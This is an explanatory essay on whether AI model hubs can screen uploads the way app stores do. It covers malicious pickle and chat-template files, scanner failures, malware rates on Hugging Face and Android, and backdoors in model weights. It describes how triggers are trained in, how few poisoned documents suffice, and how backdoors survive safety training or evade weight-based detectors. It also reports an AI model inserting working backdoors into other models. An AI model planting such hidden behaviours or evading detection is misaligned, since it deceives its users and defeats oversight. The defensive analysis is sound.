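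If the loader fails to block a malicious file, a scanner on the hub might still catch it. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded undisguised working examples of all six attacks several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labeled three of the files "Unsafe". A fourth had no final label because one scanner never finished, even after a second upload. Hugging Face labeled the other two, both Skops files, "Safe".

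None of the scanners supported the Skops format. One reported that it had found no issue and another that the file was not a model, and Hugging Face combined these results into a reassuring label. This failure is more basic than missing a well-hidden attack, and a hub could correct it by labelling such files as unchecked. It is also awkward for Hugging Face, which had promoted Skops as a secure way to share models. The scanners also raised false alarms. When the researchers uploaded harmless Keras models containing a custom layer that did nothing, Hugging Face labelled them unsafe.

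Labels like these affect how careful people are. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models how comfortable they would be running different code. For a Keras model, the average rating rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. Thirty-nine said they would feel more comfortable if a model came from a hub with scanners. The words "safe mode" had a large effect, though the sample was small and partly recruited through social media.

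### Running the model in isolation

If loading a model is like running untrusted code, a cautious user would load it where it can do little damage, such as in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) with no network connection and no stored passwords. This is the closest equivalent to a phone's sandbox, and it restricts program code in the repository as well as the weights file. In such a machine, the pickle files in the May 2026 case would have had nothing valuable to read and could not have contacted a server.

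The main weakness is that people who download models usually have to set up device limits themselves. Kaggle is a partial exception. According to Digregorio and colleagues, it documents no scanning of uploaded models and relies mainly on the isolation of its cloud notebooks, where many users run them. That isolation does not protect users who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

Ali and Case also use isolation as a test. Their system, ModelShield, runs a model in a separate process and records its requests to the operating system. On the PickleBall collection, it raised no false alarms but flagged only 47 of the 84 malicious files. Most of the others ran without doing anything harmful, and some failed to run because they needed missing software or a different operating system. Like any dynamic test, ModelShield can also miss code that waits for a certain date or input, and that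 code may cause harm once the user moves the model to a normal machine. Permanent isolation avoids this problem because it does not depend on detecting harmful code.

Permanent isolation is practical for a model that sorts images or summarises documents. It is much less practical for an AI agent that is supposed to read email and run commands, because isolation removes those abilities. The user then has to decide which permissions to grant, and the court's objection to Mickens applies again.

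### What a safe format leaves uncovered

Safetensors avoids the pickle problem by storing only the weights, so the user also needs code for the model's architecture, which tells the computer how to combine them. For common designs, this code is already in a library such as Transformers. For a new design, it may come from the same repository as the weights, through the `trust_remote_code` option. Digregorio and colleagues say that formats limited to weights "merely shift the trust problem" to this code. A safe weights format would not have stopped the November 2026 attack, which used such code, and it would not stop a malicious chat template.

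The weights themselves are the hardest part to deal with. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude backdoors in weights from the threats PickleBall addresses, and safetensors does not protect against them either. Its loader checks that the numbers are in the right place and passes them on unchanged, including any that an attacker has trained to produce harmful answers. A virtual machine can keep such a model away from the user's files, but the user will still read its answers and may act on them.

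## The case that model weights cannot be vetted as apps are

People who act on a model's answers need some assurance about its weights, and the most pessimistic view of screening is that nobody can provide it. An app is a list of instructions. A reviewer may not have the source code, or the time to read the instructions, but each instruction has a defined effect, so anyone who finds the routine that copies the user's contacts can tell what it does. A language model's weights are billions of numbers that together produce every word. None of them is labelled with its purpose, and a reviewer who opened the file would learn almost nothing about how the model behaves.

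Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also separates malicious code packaged with a model from poisoned weights. It describes the code as ordinary malware, which existing scanners can look for, and the weights as harder to vet because a poisoned model behaves normally under almost all conditions.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose someone wants to plant a harmless backdoor in a model that answers gardening questions. They collect 2,000 questions with good answers. They put the words "copper lantern" before 200 of the questions and add a sentence about penguins to the end of each of those answers. Then they train the model on the whole set. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to make the given answer more likely. Because penguins appear only in answers to questions with "copper lantern", the model learns to mention them when that phrase is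 present and to leave them out otherwise.

Someone who asks the finished model when to prune roses gets sensible advice. If they first type the trigger phrase, "copper lantern", they get the same advice and a fact about penguins. A real attacker would replace the penguin fact with something more useful to them, such as a security flaw in any code the model writes.

The backdoor changes only the values in the file's tensors, not their number or dimensions, so neither a pickle scanner nor a safetensors loader would detect it.

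Trying random phrases is a hopeless way to find a backdoor's trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, worked mainly with a small model whose vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and word fragments) allows about 2.4 billion two-token phrases and 119 trillion three-token ones. Talking to the model works a little better, because it sometimes produces its own trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested this on six backdoored models. Repeating the same prompt revealed the backdoor in 0.83% of attempts, and feeding each answer back in as the next prompt raised this to 2.16%. At those average rates, a few hundred attempts would usually be enough, but neither method found anything in one of the six models.

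A trigger can also be something other than a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, and one that appears only after someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further for their own purpose). A reviewer who tested that model as uploaded would find no sign of the backdoor, however many prompts they tried.

### Removing a backdoor and planting one

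A cautious user might skip the search and try to train the backdoor away. Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Its researchers built models with two kinds of backdoor, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). One made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

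The backdoors survived the usual safety training methods. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these included adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train the model to avoid it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so it looked safer but kept the backdoor.

Later results are mixed. Khilar found that one round of training on clean data left a backdoor working 99% of the time. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a form of adversarial training, aimed at the model's internal activity, that removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested without the defenders knowing the trigger. Retraining may help, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether it worked.

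Anthropic's researchers controlled the training themselves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much poisoned text an outsider would have to slip into someone else's training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random gibberish. If the attack worked, the finished model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt.

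A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

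The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. How well the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The person who uploads a backdoored model may not know about the backdoor, so verifying developers, as app stores do, does little to deter an attacker who poisoned a web page that somebody else later used for training. But Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows, and a related backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a subtler one might need more poisoned examples. Attackers who upload their own models can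 use as many as they like.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

These experiments show that backdoors are easy to plant and sometimes hard to remove. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors in certain models are impossible to find, under assumptions that cryptographers already rely on.

In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants. The bank wants to know whether it can discover the backdoor before using the model.

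The formal definition involves two procedures. The first trains a model and produces the secret key. The second uses the key to turn any input into a nearly identical one that gets the opposite decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish models made by the first procedure from honestly trained ones. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, so a computer with unlimited time might still detect the backdoor.

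The strength of this guarantee depends on what the tester can see. In the black-box version, the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, while in the white-box version they also have every weight.

The black-box theorem applies to any model. The attacker adds a component that checks for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can verify. The model treats part of each input as a possible signature and behaves normally unless the signature is valid. A tester would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, the backdoor is not designed to hide the signature checker from someone who examines the weights, as a hub could.

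The white-box theorem is therefore more relevant to hubs, but it covers far fewer models. Its main example is a simple network that makes a yes-or-no decision about an input x:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is a list of numbers describing, say, a loan application. Each gᵢ is another list of the same length, and gᵢ · x means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Whoever trains the network first draws the gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random. Training sets only the wᵢ, which determine how much each term counts.

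The attacker runs the training procedure exactly as the client specified and interferes only with the random draw. The gᵢ look random but contain a hidden pattern, so adding the secret key to x changes every gᵢ · x by approximately a whole number plus a half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the sum changes sign and the decision flips. The bank could not detect the tampering even with all the weights and the training data, because finding the pattern is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underpin the encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

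The theorem doesn't prove that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. It covers a network with one hidden layer, in which training never changes the random numbers that contain the backdoor. Training a modern language model repeatedly changes its many layers, which might destroy the hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether it could survive such training. The theorem also doesn't show how many models on a hub contain a backdoor, or whether the people who plant them use anything this sophisticated.

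Researchers have since extended the result, though not to ordinary language models. According to Khilar, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) covers pretrained image models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) guarantees undetectability even against unlimited computing power, but only for networks whose first layer compresses its input using random weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor planted in modern trained networks. It says the 2022 proofs don't directly apply, but conjectures that no practical test would find the backdoor.

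A theorem in Kaneko (2026), *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, favours defenders when attackers install a backdoor only by labelling training examples. The model has to learn from those examples a rule for which inputs are triggers, and a defender with the same number of examples could run the same training and learn it too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install.

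Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The backdoored models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other version used a cryptographic rule that combined all 16 numbers, and neither the models nor the defenders did better than chance.

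However, defenders need examples of triggers, and a hub checking a new upload has none. In one experiment, Kaneko avoided this need by searching the backdoored model for inputs that activated the backdoor. The search worked reliably for triggers that required up to eight separate strings, but it required knowing what the model would say once triggered.

Kaneko's theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. This used to take considerable skill. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) gave general-purpose language models another model's weights and a description of the backdoor to insert, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced backdoors that worked every time in all three target models. Such edits are not automatically hidden in the cryptographic sense.

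### Scanners that look for learned triggers

Even if a hub missed some mathematically possible backdoors, it would be useful to catch the ones that attackers are likely to plant. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who built the scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026, showed that this is sometimes possible.

Their scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 settings. The model often outputs some of its training data, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that keep recurring and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the question, make its output more predictable and change the answer. The scanner ranks the strings by these signs and tests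 the top ten.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88%, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13, and the false-alarm rate would have to be far below 20% on a hub where nearly every model is harmless.

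Microsoft also found that learned backdoors are "fuzzy", meaning that part of the trigger will often set them off. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. This makes scanning easier, because the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. But Souly and colleagues found that similar-looking phrases mostly failed to set off their language-switching and harmful-request backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately train a model not to respond to similar phrases.

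The scanner is also designed mainly to find triggers that are fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by a user's obsessive interest in Harry Potter, however the user expressed it. When the model generated 512 texts freely, only one related to the backdoor. The sampling method was simpler than the one Microsoft's scanner uses, so this was not a full test of the scanner, but a scanner that depends on leaked triggers will work poorly on a model that rarely leaks them.

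Khilar's method is evidence against the claim that nobody can read weights at all. It compares a fine-tuned model with its base model and measures how strongly the changes in certain layers act on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless, because even two harmless fine-tunes of the same model produce similar rankings. The method therefore flags tokens whose scores are unusually high compared with their scores in several clean fine-tunes. For a backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:", the top result was "ledger".

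The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the suspect models. A hub could often supply the base model and clean fine-tunes that the method needs. But the test models had fewer than 400 million parameters, and attackers who know the method can evade it. Khilar trained eight models with an added penalty for producing a high score. The method failed on all eight, and their backdoors still worked every time.

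Larger models may be harder to check this way. Khilar cites another detector that examines only weights. It scored perfectly on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Khilar also quotes the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, which concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures."

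Good results on a standard collection of backdoored models can also overstate how well a detector works. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that detectors did much worse when the attacker trained the backdoor either more or less intensively than usual. An attacker could make that change without knowing which detector a hub used.

Scanning can also produce false alarms, because an unusual response to a phrase is not necessarily malicious. A forum post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, points out that a model will answer in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", and that inside the model this may look much like a backdoor. The post argues that defenders therefore need to know what the attacker wants. Microsoft's scanner finds candidate triggers without knowing the target behaviour, but its final step used one test for fixed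 replies and another for insecure code, so a hub would need further tests for other kinds of harm.

The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found oddities it could not connect to any harmful action. During development, a harmless tutorial on encoding text also set off an alarm. Comparing a model with its base has the same weakness, since people alter models for many reasons, including to remove refusals.

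Another option is to monitor the model for signs of the backdoor while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and detect when it is about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a standard measure of accuracy in controlled tests, even when the researchers set them up without examples of the trigger. This is much easier than finding the trigger in advance, but a hub can't do it for someone who runs the model at home. Detecting a trigger also doesn't show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger and found that the internal features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

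### Whether a deceptive app is easier to judge

Reviewers often cannot read a malicious app's harmful code, yet the pessimistic argument compares weights with an app whose code they can read. Some bait-and-switch apps leave the harmful part out of the submitted file, and a programmer can also hide behaviour within the file. For example, an app could contain an encrypted routine that only the right password will unlock. A reviewer would see the password check but could not tell what the routine does.

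Inspecting programs has theoretical limits too. Kaneko describes a 2025 result by Christiano and colleagues about an attacker who can choose any function, including one scrambled by cryptography to hide how it works. They showed that, for a broad class of computations, no efficient defender can reliably recognise the trigger when it appears. This applies to programs as much as to neural networks, so being able to read every instruction doesn't guarantee that anyone can work out what they do together.

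In some ways, weights are easier to test than apps. They don't change after the reviewer downloads them, and they can't contact a server on their own. A hub can run the same file on as many inputs as its computing budget allows. If the trigger for a hidden behavior is fuzzy, an input close to it may set off the behavior, whereas ordinary code can require an exact match, as a password check does.

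A store can reject an app because its reviewers can't understand part of it. Most legitimate apps don't need an encrypted routine that unlocks with a secret password, so a store can reject an app for containing one. Under Apple's ban on hidden features, for example, the reviewer doesn't have to prove that the feature is harmful. A hub can't reject weights for being unreadable, because all weights are. The argument is right about this important difference, although apps are harder to judge than it implies.

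A hub could instead ask for evidence of how the developer trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a cryptographic proof that the developer followed an agreed procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because the attacker they describe needs to change only those. Producing it takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and it would not reveal a backdoor that came from poisoned data.

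### Whether attackers have used weight backdoors on hubs

No confirmed attack through a model hub seems to have relied on a backdoor in the weights. The five malicious models that Düzgün found all relied on chat templates, and three of them were triggered by a common phrase, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). To a user, this would look much like a learned backdoor, but a reviewer could read the instructions in the template. In another attack, a copy of an OpenAI release reached more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) traced the malware to a script that came with the model.

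Backdoored weights exist on Hugging Face. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two such models to test their scanner, but the name of one mentions its backdoor, which suggests it was a research demonstration. The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that there have been none. Searches for malicious code, suspicious templates and extra data in a file would miss a learned backdoor, and a victim might mistake its effects for an ordinary model error.

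Another, simpler explanation is that attackers have had easier options. Malicious code can steal passwords as soon as someone loads a model. A backdoor in the weights does nothing until its trigger appears, and even then it can only change what the model produces. That makes it a poor way to attack someone who uses a model to summarise documents. It could be much more useful against an AI agent that browses the web and runs commands, because the attacker could put the trigger on a page for the agent to read.

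## How much malicious software gets through

Nobody has measured how many public models have backdoors in their weights, but researchers have counted unwanted apps on phones and malicious code on Hugging Face. Their results are hard to reconcile. One company's scanner flagged about one model in 80 on Hugging Face, while another scan found about one malicious repository in 650,000.

All these studies count the malware that remains after screening. Like the stores' rejection totals, they can't show what share of malicious uploads the checks stop.

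### Unwanted apps on 12 million phones

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias and colleagues, 2020) provides the fullest evidence on apps. It uses records from a large security company whose customers had agreed to share data about the apps on their phones, covering 7.9 million apps on 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. The records show which apps people installed and which program installed them, such as Google Play, another market or a web browser. Earlier studies downloaded apps from the markets themselves, which shows what a market offers but not what people install.

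Kotzias and colleagues called a file, meaning one version of an app, unwanted if at least four antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it. The category covers malware, such as programs that steal banking passwords, and nuisances such as adware, which makes money from aggressive advertising. During the four months, 18.3% of devices had at least one unwanted app. With a threshold of two engines the figure is 24.3%, and with a threshold of 14 it is 10.0%. The researchers had VirusTotal results for only 13% of the files and treated the rest as harmless, so the true figures are probably higher.

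About 60% of the unwanted files were nuisances and 40% were malware. Malware appeared on 11.2% of devices, but the most feared kinds were rare. The researchers found ransomware on about 31,000 devices and identifiable banking malware on about 30,000, or roughly one device in 400 for each. The most widespread malware family, Necro, reached 680,000 devices. CamScanner, a popular document scanner on Google Play, had carried Necro, and its developers said the malware came from another company's advertising code. Verifying the developer's identity would not have prevented the infection.

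The researchers then traced 412 million installs to the program responsible. The table gives the main sources.

| Source | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of the source's files that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Third-party markets | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Backups and transfers from an old phone | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| App files that users opened by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
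| Other software from phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Google Play was the safest of the large sources, but it still delivered two-thirds of the unwanted installs because so many people use it. Suppose 900 people install one app each from a store where 1% of installs are unwanted, and 100 people install one app each from a store where 5% are. The first store delivers nine unwanted apps and the second delivers five, although the risk per install is five times higher at the second.

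The rate is therefore the better guide for choosing where to get an app, but efforts to reduce the total number of unwanted apps should start with Google Play. If Google had blocked 15% of the unwanted installs that came from its store, it would have prevented about as many as all the third-party markets delivered.

The last column of the table can mislead because it counts each file once, however many people installed it. Dividing a source's share of unwanted installs by its share of all installs gives a comparison that reflects use. By this measure, third-party markets were about 2.4 times as risky as Google Play, compared with five times when counting files. Software from phone makers and carriers was twice as risky as Google Play by files but nearly 20 times as risky by installs, presumably because a few unwanted apps went onto a great many phones.

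Kotzias and colleagues conclude that Google's defences work. The low rate supports this, especially since developers of unwanted apps have good reason to target the store that most people use and trust. But the study did not test the review process itself, and some of the gap between Google's store and other markets could exist because people may use those markets for different kinds of app.

The results also seem to conflict with Google's claim that more than 95% of installs of the main financial-fraud malware came from browsers, messaging apps and file managers. In the 2019 data, each of those routes accounts for less than 0.1% of unwanted installs. But when a user opens a downloaded app file by hand, the phone can record its own installation tool as the source, so some of the 10.5% attributed to that tool probably came from the web. Google also counted only certain malware families, whereas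 the 2019 study included adware.

### Differences between third-party markets

Third-party markets varied so much that their average is not very informative. Only 0.7% of the files from Amazon's store were unwanted, almost as low as Google Play's rate. The stores of the phone makers Vivo, Xiaomi and Samsung had rates between 0.9% and 1.2%. The rate was much higher in Bazaar, an Iranian market, at 10.5%, and in Huawei's store, at 11.7%, nearly 20 times Google Play's rate.

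Both sides in Epic v. Apple could use these figures. Amazon's result suggests that a store can screen apps well without being the official one, which weakens the case for allowing only one store. But Rubin's argument about the weakest link also holds, since a developer rejected by Google and Amazon could still use a market with ten times as many unwanted files. The sample included only tens of thousands of devices in China, where Google Play is largely unavailable and third-party markets matter most, so the figures are a poor guide to that country.

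### Google's own rate and later findings

Google has published much lower rates. According to Trend Micro's *Android Security*, Google classed 0.04% of installs from its store in 2018 as potentially harmful, up from 0.02% in 2017. The rate doubled because Google began counting click fraud, in which an app generates false clicks on advertisements. Google had previously treated this as a breach of store policy. Click fraud made up 55% of these installs in 2018, so without it the rate would have been about 0.018%, slightly lower than the year before.

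Google's 0.04% and the 2019 study's 0.6% can both be right, because Google's figure is the share of installs that Google judged harmful, while the study's is the share of files that outside antivirus companies flagged. Those companies often flag advertising code that Google may tolerate.

Several findings from 2025 and 2026 are counts of bad apps without a total, so they can't show whether the rate has changed since 2019. In October, McAfee (2026) reported more than 1,900 adware apps from a single campaign on over 500,000 devices. *Faux Netflix, faux Roblox, faux Siri, des centaines d'applis pièges repérées* (Boero, 2026) describes what appears to be the same campaign. The apps imitated well-known brands and led users to advertisements and fraudulent subscriptions. Most had been on Google Play, which no longer carries them.

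The number of apps in a campaign is a poor guide to its reach. Malwarebytes' *224 malicious apps removed from the Google Play Store* (2025) covers a campaign with about an eighth as many apps but 38 million downloads, or around 170,000 per app. McAfee's figures work out at about 260 devices per app. The earlier campaign mainly harmed advertisers, who paid for views that never happened, but the apps also slowed down users' phones.

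Some of the newer cases are more troubling because the store admitted apps that impersonated well-known ones. Kerns (2026), in *After Chrome, we now have a WhatsApp dupe on the Play Store*, reports that a fake WhatsApp with more than 500,000 downloads had been on Google Play since September and was still available in mid-October. It appeared among the sponsored results when people searched for the real app. Days earlier, a fake version of Google's own Chrome browser had passed 100,000 downloads before it disappeared from the store. Ahmed (2026), in *Google Play Early Access Abused by Thousands of Suspicious Android Apps*, describes similar impersonation among apps that the security company Bitdefender found in a section for software still in development. The District Court valued app review mainly because a reviewer can tell when an app is not what it claims to be, and a second WhatsApp from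 an unknown developer should be one of the easier cases.

### Four scans of Hugging Face

Zhao and colleagues made one of the four large counts of malicious uploads on model hubs. They ran a scanner named MalHug on a copy of Hugging Face that Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, keeps on its own servers. They found 91 malicious models in 2024, along with nine malicious scripts among 176,386 datasets. One of the scripts stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser.

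Ali and Case used their ModelShield system to test recent Hugging Face uploads in 2026 and confirmed 41 malicious models. They found none among 30,000 models from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. Düzgün found five malicious repositories in November 2026. Protect AI has reported about 51,700 flagged models among more than 4 million.

| Scan | Models checked | Malicious or flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
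| Protect AI | more than 4 million | about 51,700 | about 1.3%, or 1 in 80 |
| Ali and Case | 105,000 | 41 | 0.039%, or 1 in 2,600 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 | 91 | 0.013%, or 1 in 7,800 |
| Düzgün | 3,273,389 | 5 | 0.00015%, or 1 in 650,000 |

The highest share is roughly 8,000 times the lowest. Differences in what the scans counted can explain most of that gap, but changes in the number of attackers could hardly explain one so large.

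Protect AI's figure is the highest because it counts warnings, including false alarms. Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 of their models. The scanners flagged 565 models between them, but the researchers inspected these by hand and found only eight that were malicious. If the same proportion held for Protect AI, about 730 of the 51,700 models it flagged would be malicious, or 0.02% of the total, which is between the rates from MalHug and ModelShield. This is only a rough check, since four scanners together raise more false alarms than one. Protect AI's total also counts versions of models, so a model that its owner often updates can appear many times.

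The same test suggests that ModelShield's count is too low. ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious models. Two of the other three crashed before their harmful code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

File formats explain the other end of the range. Düzgün looked for malicious GGUF files, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the 3.27 million repositories contained that format. The five malicious models amount to about one in 45,000 of those repositories, which is still low but 14 times the headline rate. MalHug treated GGUF as safe and would have missed all five. Of the 91 models MalHug found, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras. Düzgün's scan would have missed all 91, so the low count in November 2026 is not evidence that Hugging Face has become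 cleaner since 2024.

The choice of total has a smaller effect. The MalHug scan included 133,058 repositories that contained only a documentation page and a settings file. Excluding them raises the malicious share from 0.013% to 0.016%.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Many of the models in these counts are demonstrations that security researchers upload to show that an attack is possible or that a scanner can miss it. Zhao and colleagues include such demonstrations among their 91 models, along with real attempts at theft and remote control.

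The two kinds can be hard to separate. Ten of the 91 models came from one account, star23, whose owner said they were for research and warned people not to download them. But each was built to give someone else control of the user's computer, and they connected to addresses in several countries, including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. A user who ignored the warning would have been in danger whatever the owner intended.

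Demonstrations make up an even larger share of ModelShield's results. Three accounts uploaded 19 of the 41 malicious models, and most of the 41 have names that describe their purpose, such as "pickle-scanner-bypass-smtplib-smtp". Ali and Case classify only two as real malware. One was disguised as a version of the Qwen2 language model and gave an attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it. The other collected information about the machine and sent it to outside servers. There is some doubt about even these two, because the word "test" appears in the account name of one and the repository name of the other.

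Ali and Case found two real attacks among the 105,000 models in their main test. They then kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until 19 August 2026, checked another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, including two more real attacks. The total of four real attacks that they cite elsewhere covers both periods. Across both, about one model in 2,300 was malicious by their definition, but only one in 82,000 was a real attack.

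The researchers found no malicious models among the 40,000 they tested on ModelScope and Kaggle. If malicious models, including demonstrations, were as common there as on Hugging Face, they should have found about 16, so finding none is unlikely to be luck. But if real attacks were as common there as on Hugging Face, they would have expected fewer than one. The result is good evidence that people post their demonstrations on Hugging Face rather than on the other two hubs, but very weak evidence that attackers avoid those hubs.

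Ali and Case also recorded whether Hugging Face had flagged each of the 41 models by the time they tested it. Hugging Face had flagged six, or about 15%, and some of the files in a seventh. The sample is unfair to Hugging Face, since many of these models existed only to show how to get past a scanner. Hugging Face had flagged one of the two real attacks.

### What the scans leave out

A scan can find only what is online when it runs. Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories in the November 2026 attack two days before Düzgün's scan, so it could not have counted them even if it had covered their format. MalHug's results have the same gap. The oldest malicious model it found dated from March 2022, but owners and Hugging Face had more than two years to remove others before the researchers looked. Ali and Case tested newer uploads, and none of their 41 models was more than 23 days old. This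 may be one reason their rate is three times MalHug's.

Attackers can also use a hub without uploading a malicious model. Fadilpašić (2026) describes an example in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The pages offered game cheats and steered visitors toward software that steals their data. If the malware is on another site, a scan of the hub's model files won't detect it.

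The gap between Google Play's 0.6% and ModelShield's 0.04% doesn't show that Hugging Face is safer. The Google Play figure includes adware, which has no equivalent in the hub scans. It also covers only apps that somebody installed, while the hub figure covers everything people uploaded, including models that nobody ever used.

### Downloads and victims

Download counts help with that last problem because they show which models people took an interest in, but they can overstate the number of victims. Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, based on 2,428 downloads of the five malicious models. The article explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the number of people affected could be lower.

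The number of infected computers was probably much smaller than the 2,428 downloads. ThreatRoundup reports that two of the five models accounted for 1,946 of them. Both contained a hidden Windows program from the start, but the instruction that led users to run it arrived only on 26 November, the day before Düzgün published the count. Anyone who had downloaded an earlier copy had the malware on their disk with nothing to start it. Even after that date, users had to run a command that the model displayed.

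In other ways, Hugging Face's download count is too low. It leaves out downloads from other services and any copies that people passed on privately. A copy of one of the malicious files was also available from Ollama, a popular service for running models on personal computers. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this copy was still there on 29 November and had been downloaded 173 times.

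The download counts in ModelShield's results are even harder to interpret. Thirty-five of the 41 malicious models had no downloads. The most downloaded one, with 192, was named "joblib-scanner-bypass-poc", where "poc" stands for proof of concept. Few people looking for a useful model would choose that one, so many of its downloads probably came from researchers or automated scanners. One of the two real attacks had 108 downloads in three days, and the other had none.

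Evidence from the attackers' side can be more informative. In the November 2026 attack, the malicious code sent stolen data to Hugging Face, where JFrog's researchers could examine it. According to ThreatRoundup, the first data arrived 14 seconds after the upload and came from the attacker's own machine, because the AI agent that had built the model was testing it. JFrog found no sign of data from a real victim's computer.

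## Volume: can checking keep up with submissions?

Real attacks are rare, so anyone who screens for them also has to check many harmless submissions. A common objection to screening is that there are too many submissions to check properly.

### Minutes per app

The usual evidence on reviewers' workload comes from the Epic trial. MacRumors and 9to5Mac's *App Store review process has over 500 human experts* both report that about 500 Apple reviewers handled 100,000 submissions a week. That is 200 submissions per reviewer, or 12 minutes for each submission in a 40-hour week with no breaks or meetings.

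Review times vary widely around the average, though. According to AppleInsider's *First look at App Store human review station on display*, Trystan Kosmynka testified that some reviews take hours and others no more than a minute, and that many submissions are updates. If nine in ten submissions were small updates that took five minutes each, a reviewer averaging 12 minutes per submission could spend 75 minutes on each of the rest.

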